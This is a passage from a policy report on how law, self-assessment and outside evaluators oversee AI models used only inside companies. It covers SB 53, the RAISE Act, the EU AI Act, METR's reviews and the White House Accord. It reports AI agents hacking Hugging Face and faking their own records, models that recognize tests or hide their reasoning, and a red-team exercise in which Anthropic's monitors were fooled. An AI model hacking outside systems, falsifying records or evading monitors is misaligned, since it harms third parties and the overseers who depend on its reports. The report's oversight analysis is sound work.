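The outside investigators had depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning to find out what the agents were trying to do. Blumenthal wrote that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for this investigation, were warning that technical changes in Astra could make such investigations harder.

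## What current law requires of models used only inside a company

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law, SB 53, on companies' internal use of AI models. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the law did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake.

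The legal half of premise 3 is that many of a developer's duties begin when it releases a model. In California and New York, this is true of the duty to inform the public. Duties to inform officials begin earlier, but officials receive only a summary written by the company. In the European Union, it is unclear whether the law covers a model that never leaves the company.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its code of practice |
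|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if anyone develops, deploys or operates them in New York | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger for the main report | Giving outsiders the model to use | The same | Placing the model on the market |
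| Reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Disputed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
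| Can the public read reports on internal use? | No | No | Generally not |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law leaves the framework's content largely to the company.

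The company must also publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, so a company that gives its best model only to a few business partners must still publish a report. Inviting METR to evaluate a model does not count as deployment.

California requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, whereas in New York the state's own office has to agree to the change. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. New York lets its office share them with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing reports with the legislature and other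 agencies mentions incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but not these summaries.

Both states define a "critical safety incident" as any of the same four events. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

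Breaking into another company's servers is not a reportable incident in itself. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. The deception category comes closest to applying, since some agents faked parts of their own records. But they did so during a test, and lawyers could dispute whether a test designed to provoke hacking is also designed to provoke deception.

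If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have met California's deadline easily, because it disclosed its role the day after discovering it. New York's rule might have been harder to meet, because its 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI's staff had been seeing parts of the problem since late May, and a regulator could ask when they had seen enough to reasonably believe this.

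Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

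SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer who notices something odd in training code that a model wrote but has no responsibility for safety incidents. That engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists, so they would not protect employees who took their worries to Axios.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's law. One addition bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the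 companies that have filed, but the statement does not have to list their models. The text published by the New York State Senate also allows the office to consider further reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined these laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They argue that lawmakers borrowed their approach from product regulation, in which a company finishes developing a product before selling it, a sequence that internal models do not follow.

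Customers get a model with content filters and training to refuse harmful requests, through an interface that restricts and records their use. Employees may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and some can change its standing instructions or connect it to other systems. A customer's chatbot usually has little access to sensitive data, but an internal model may work with detailed records of users' behavior or the company's own code.

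An internal model is also harder to define than one sold to customers, who want a product that stays the same from one week to the next. A company can retrain an internal model every day, split it into variants for different teams, and have one model direct several others. It may then be unclear what a regulator is supposed to assess.

Kwon and Casper derive three gaps from these differences. One, which they call scope ambiguity, is that it is often unclear when duties begin. Both state laws require a company's framework to cover how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A team might try a model on a few experiments in March and depend on it by June without anyone making an identifiable decision to use it extensively. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but it has a clearer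 gap, since its ban on noncompliant deployment applies only to models that leave the developer's custody.

The laws also require checks at fixed times, which leaves a gap because models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. At Anthropic's recent pace, a quarter's progress is larger than the average gap between its best internal and public models. The EU code ties reassessment to changes in the model, not the calendar, which is better in principle, but the company still judges which changes are material.

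The remaining gap is regulators' access to information. To show that a law applies, they may need to know how much computing power a company used, what the model can do and who uses it, but they often can't compel the company to tell them until they have shown that it applies. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which submit their trial plans before testing.

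This circle is a smaller obstacle than it sounds for companies as famous as OpenAI and Anthropic, because California already knows they exist. It is harder to know which models they have and what those models are doing, and even New York's filings won't show that. The quarterly summaries might, but neither state requires the underlying test data or gives officials a way to check the summaries.

Kwon and Casper think the gaps persist partly because a model that speeds up research is doing useful work and being tested at the same time, so any line between use and testing is somewhat arbitrary. Detailed reporting is also risky for companies because it could reveal trade secrets, and competition discourages them from spending time on the security that their most valuable internal models need.

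Kwon and Casper discuss having duties begin when a model does important work, gains access to sensitive systems or runs with fewer safeguards, whatever the company calls the model. This would target the right models, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of what its models do. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless customer-service bot and miss a dangerous model that does research. Kwon and Casper also suggest adding test data to the confidential reports, and barring a company from external releases until its internal use complies. That ban would have little effect on a company that had already stopped releasing its best models.

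### Whether the EU Act covers a model that never reaches the market

The EU's AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives arguments for and against the view that the Act covers it, and favors the view that it does. Its author, Matteo Pistillo, also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

The argument that the Act does not cover models used only inside a company depends on the Act's distinction between AI models and AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service". For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market. Article 3(63) supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping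 before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

The case for coverage has four steps.

1. A model by itself is a file of numbers. To do research it needs software, permissions and computers, and together these make up an AI system.
2. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
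3. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

The European Commission's guidelines also support this view, since they list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before internal use begins.

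A company could still invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. To explain the difference, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals rules, which define scientific research as controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year and count scaling up production as product research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, but not a model that works out how to use chips more efficiently in the next big training run.

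The analogy has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and a purely scientific finding about AI may end up in a product a year later. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the argument, accepts that the Commission might define scientific research more broadly.

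Pistillo's four steps are plausible, but the third depends on a recital, and recitals can guide the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles. Recital 97 also supports the opposing argument, because it exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose research model is building its next commercial product would struggle to use that exemption. A company that had stopped releasing new models would have a better case, and it could strengthen its claim to be outside the law by closing its loop more completely.

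Kwon and Casper also lean toward the view that the law covers models used only inside a company, though they, like Pistillo, leave the question open. They rely on Pistillo's earlier paper for much of their reading of the law, so the two analyses are not independent.

A company could also try to avoid the EU AI Act by keeping the model on American computers and forbidding its European staff to use it. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems whose output is used in the Union, so it might still apply if staff in Paris used code that the model had written. Enforcing it would require somebody in Europe to know that the model wrote the code.

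For a model that does go on sale in Europe, some duties start well before release. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. When a signatory places a model on the market, it must report how people have used the model to develop other models, and how it plans to use other AI to develop the model further over the next six months. European officials should therefore learn about part of the loop, but only after the work described has taken place.

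These early duties give a company a reason to care whether it calls a model a future product or an internal prototype. OpenAI used both descriptions for its research model within a week. Kwon and Casper think that if the model was never going on the market, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework and serious incident reports, because the detailed reports are due when a model is placed on the market. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as already on the market, the company arguably owes the detailed report too.

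### A research model below the threshold

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in sales has released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but internally uses a different one, trained with 6 × 10^25, that writes training code and doubles the speed of the company's research. This case is realistic, since Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations.

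Under California's SB 53, the company is a large frontier developer because of the model it released. But its duties to publish a framework, summarize risks from internal use and report incidents apply only to its "frontier models", and the research model isn't one. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

The whistleblower rules are broader and cover danger from any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. They could therefore protect a safety employee who warns the Attorney General about a research model that the company has no duty to mention. The employee would not have that protection if the company had never started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York uses the same definition of a frontier model, so its law would not cover the research model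 either.

Both states count the original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the company used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the research model would become a frontier model, perhaps in the middle of a project. The count for a successor trained from scratch would start at zero, even if the research model had written all its code. Neither definition mentions the computing power used to run a model, so running ten thousand copies for a year would not change the count.

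The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Recital 111 counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data toward that total. Training the research model took six times that many operations. The European duties, like most of the American ones, apply to individual models, but the company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never placed on the market. California's law plainly covers internal use, but the research model is too small to fall under it.

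A fixed threshold will also miss more models over time. If the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely above the European threshold.

The revenue test creates another loophole. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing might train a model far above 10^26 operations and still earn too little to count as a large developer. It would have to report critical incidents, but not publish a framework or send summaries about internal use. It would also be exempt from SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. The law therefore places the fewest requirements on companies with no customers, which are the most likely to keep all their models internal.

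California has a procedure for fixing this. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still cover models and developers at the frontier. Kaplan's statement is a good reason to look beyond training compute. But SB 53 also directs the department to favor definitions that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. Training compute fits the first criterion well because a company plans it in advance, whereas the company can't know for certain how capable a model will be until after training.

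### What regulators have done

Most of the known enforcement activity is in California, and it began with an allegation about a product release. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation embarrassing because the law requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan, stick to it and be honest about it. OpenAI disputed the allegation and blamed ambiguous wording in its own safety framework, as Fortune noted in an update. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

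It was much more open about the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng reported that Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (*Rob Bonta*, 2026).

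SB 53 gives the state no power to issue subpoenas or inspect a company, so Bonta must have used his office's broader powers. This counts against the strongest version of premise 3, since a state can demand records about an unreleased model without a law written for that purpose. But Bonta knew to ask because the attack was already public.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state's rules to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and later signed the narrower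 SB 53.

Even if Bonta proved a violation of SB 53, the fine would be at most $1 million. Some AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, and at that rate one person would spend $1 million in about six weeks. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide sales, which is $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI had told European regulators about the attack. To fine a company over an unreleased model, the Commission would probably first have to establish that the Act covers such models.

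New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January. California's first annual report on critical incidents is due the same month, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information. SB 53 does not require that report to cover the quarterly summaries on internal use, so the public may not learn how many companies sent them.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for companies that supply the military. For incident reports, both states can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of their own.

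In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* said that California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI. In November 2026, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* still treated SB 53 as a law that California was putting into effect, with consequences for the rest of the country and abroad.

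If Congress pre-empted the state laws, the effect on oversight of internal models would depend on what replaced them. Federal rules that covered internal use and gave officials access to the underlying evidence could provide much stronger oversight than quarterly summaries do. If the federal rules applied only at release, like the deployment ban in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, pre-emption would remove the American reporting duties that apply before release.

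## Company self-assessment and invited outside evaluators

American law mostly gives officials summaries written by the companies, so oversight depends heavily on how well a company checks its own work and on the few outsiders it lets in. According to premise 5, neither makes up for what the public loses when a company keeps a model internal. The best evidence comes from METR, which in 2026 reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, examined the internal models of four companies, and sent staff to work in Anthropic's offices.

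### What companies do themselves

The case for letting companies assess themselves is that they know their models best and have the most to lose. Their staff have the weights, training data and logs, and work with the models daily. An outside evaluator may need weeks to learn what an engineer could explain in an hour. Incidents also set companies back. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the attack on Hugging Face.

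But the company would not bear all the losses from a disaster. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while people with no stake in the company could lose far more. Stopping work also costs the company money immediately, whereas the catastrophe may never happen. Even a company that knows about a danger may not act on it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

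Most developers have a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do about them, but the company can rewrite it. Mowshowitz relays criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Calvin also objects that a second, weaker framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be necessary in a field that changes this fast, but it leaves California less to enforce under SB 53.

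Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which argue in detail that its models are safe enough. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. One of the report's smaller claims is that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use of its models than through customers' use, which supports the focus on closed loops.

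These reports can be frank. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be skeptical of them, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and revealed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focuses on an admission it considers more serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations.

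Outsiders had no obvious way to discover any of this, which is a point in favor of self-reporting. But a safeguard was missing for eleven months, and the public learned of it about four months after the gap closed. Mowshowitz's praise also depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which a reader of the report cannot check.

An internal audit team is supposed to catch such gaps by checking whether other teams' controls work. Ideally, it reports to a board committee rather than to the managers it is checking. At OpenAI, such a team might have asked in early July why staff were restarting cybersecurity tests after three warnings. It could read any log and interview anyone, without the delays that outside evaluators face. But its members are employees, and the company decides whether to publish their findings. An audit team and a board committee could therefore make a company much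 safer without making it any easier for outsiders to oversee.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between March and November 2026. Each time, it agreed with the overall rating but criticized part of the case.

| Review | What METR worked from | Rating METR agreed with | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | Very low but not negligible | The model may recognize tests, which would weaken the results |
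| May: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report and other private material | Very low | A staff survey provided little evidence |
| October: misalignment of the July models | The internal report only | Low | The evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence |
| November: automated research by the July models | The private report and eleven weeks of access | Low | Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold |

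The May review is the clearest example of a sound conclusion with a poor argument behind it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing questionable. It added that its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is the possibility that matters most for a closed loop.

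METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR also wrote a second version of its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the review apparently improved the public report.

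Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

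If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the recent pace, their limited capability will be less reassuring with each new model, and the company will have to depend more on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

The November review shows that a company's private and public accounts can differ even when both are accurate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative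 than "less than two".

The wording matters because a doubling is Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that the company had not reached that threshold, but the private version left open the possibility that it had. A rule against false statements would not have prevented this, because the public sentence was the company's honest best guess and omitted only its uncertainty.

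METR could not correct the impression until November 5, nearly three months later. Readers still had to take much of the correction on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR has never rejected one of Anthropic's overall ratings. METR may be too close to the company, or the ratings may have been right; nothing that has happened so far contradicts them. METR has also never concluded that the risk was unacceptable, so nobody knows whether it would be able to publish such a finding or how Anthropic would respond.

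The reviews also relied partly on evidence from public release, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that evaluators can replace it. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. In May, it again relied partly on what the public had or had not reported. Evaluators have no such record for a model that no customer has used, such as Model 2, so they need better access to make up for the missing evidence.

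### A pilot at four companies

METR had already tried out better access from February 16 to March 16, 2026, when it examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the procedure.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.
2. Each company also provided private information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
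3. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the nonpublic information that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four, which the companies had no right to approve.

METR asked which harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

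In the pilot, unlike in earlier testing, METR assessed companies instead of individual models and set the dates without regard to product launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this much more promising as a way to assess misalignment than testing one model when it goes on sale. It is useful for overseeing a closed loop because an assessor who comes every few months will see models that the company never intends to sell. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

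A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors can read a model's written reasoning, but they could not read the researcher's private notes and brainstorming. If they had been able to, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Anthropic learned about several new weaknesses in its defenses, and the public got a more informative description of them than a company would probably have written about itself.

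METR is open about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have left silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell from the published list of four whether another company joined and then left. All four stayed, but the option to leave gave each a way to avoid an embarrassing result and may have affected how hard METR pressed them.

Companies could also redact or anonymize any nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions in the public report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It concedes that this judgment was subjective and that a number of interesting details were removed without a note.

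The last weakness, METR's need for good working relationships with the companies, is harder to fix by rewriting the agreement. METR says these relationships influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although a government deciding where to look first would want those comparisons. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to publish these admissions is a reason to believe it. But an evaluator that cared less about its reputation could accept the same terms without disclosing how they affected its work.

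### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Assessing the pipelines matters in a closed loop because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell how the previous model shaped it.

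Anthropic began with two very different evaluators. The first it named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

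A month later, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, so it could survive the loss of this contract. Operational dependence is a more serious worry, because a firm whose engineers rely on Claude could lose a model they use if its evaluators conclude that Anthropic should withdraw it.

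Six employees of METR, the second evaluator, have Anthropic equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, is also an evaluator for Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in early discussions about becoming one. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research provides more limited access.

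METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic give some idea of how "employee-like" access works in practice. METR got more than it had expected, including internal measurements from training and time with researchers who could explain them. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. The company's records were probably more useful than hands-on tests for measuring the speed of research, but assessing how a model behaves would require both.

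Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but their powers are very different. Bank supervisors work for the state, have a legal right to see the books, and can order a bank to change what it is doing. An embedded evaluator can do only what its agreement with the company allows, and no announced agreement lets an evaluator stop a training run.

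In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) makes this objection much more harshly, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not really independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

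Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews. Those reviews count against the charge that METR simply approves what Anthropic does, because METR contradicted the impression left by Anthropic's public report and called the evidence on misalignment inadequate. The accounting comparison also has a practical problem, because few people outside the companies know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have friends or former colleagues inside. A strict rule against such ties would exclude some of the best assessors along with the compromised ones. Gyges has a better case on staffing and authority, since six people cannot follow everything that a company's AI agents do, and Anthropic remains free to end the arrangement.

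Stanciuc points out that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Without such standards, two companies can both announce "embedded evaluators" and mean different things. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If each team invents its own tests, outsiders will have trouble comparing a company with its rivals or with itself a year earlier.

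### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models agreed to set up.

| Layer | Who does the checking | What they check |
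|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who run the controls | The models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Whether those controls work and staff fix the problems they find |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Reports from all of the others, and whether the company fixes the problems |

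In principle, this fills one of the gaps in state law. The controls in the first layer apply during training as well as deployment, so a company can't avoid them by not releasing a model. The second and fourth layers amount to internal audit and board oversight, and the third includes a role for embedded evaluators.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu describes it as making self-regulation the official American response to a run of alarming safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

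Banks have similar layers of control, but regulators can punish them if a layer exists in policy and not in practice. Under the accord, the findings of all four layers go to the company's own board, so a company could comply fully while the public and Congress learned nothing about its internal models. If it ignored the accord, outsiders might not find out, and if they did, they could do little except complain.

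### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which is a problem even for an evaluator with excellent access. This possibility was the basis of METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March. METR also noticed some minor misbehavior then that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

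A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken a good result. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, the highest rate of misbehavior consistent with that at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 clean runs, this upper limit is about 0.3%. As an illustration, if the model suspects a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does, only 100 runs show how it acts otherwise, and the limit rises to about 3%. An evaluator would then need 10,000 runs to restore the original precision.

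A model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and might behave the same either way, so it is pessimistic to assume that the thought changes its behavior. How often the same thought occurs during real work matters most. If the model suspects a test nearly all the time, its good behavior in tests may well carry over to ordinary use. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real work, and evaluators can't determine whether a model can do this by running more tests.

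Evaluators therefore need records of what models do outside tests. In the pilot, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on real incidents, including some that companies reported privately, and on what the companies' training methods rewarded. It also examined how well the companies' monitoring worked and whether the models could do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. The models could not do so at the time, so reading their reasoning was a promising way to catch misbehavior.

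The most useful records for evaluating a closed loop would be the logs of models working on their successors. Evaluators could search them for sabotaged experiments, altered training data or unexplained changes to the grading. The raw reasoning would help explain a model's actions, although employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning. Evaluators would also want the training data, reports of past incidents, and the dates on which staff began using each model. They need either all the records or a sample they choose themselves, since a company's selection can leave out something as important as the faked records in the Hugging Face case.

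### What would make invited access independent

Companies currently choose their own evaluators. A company can pick the most lenient candidate, and the candidates know this. If a public body or an industry fund assigned evaluators instead, they would not have to worry about losing work to a more agreeable competitor. The company could still object to a particular person on security grounds. Few people are qualified to do this work, so some social ties would be unavoidable, but evaluators could disclose them and stay out of work involving close friends.

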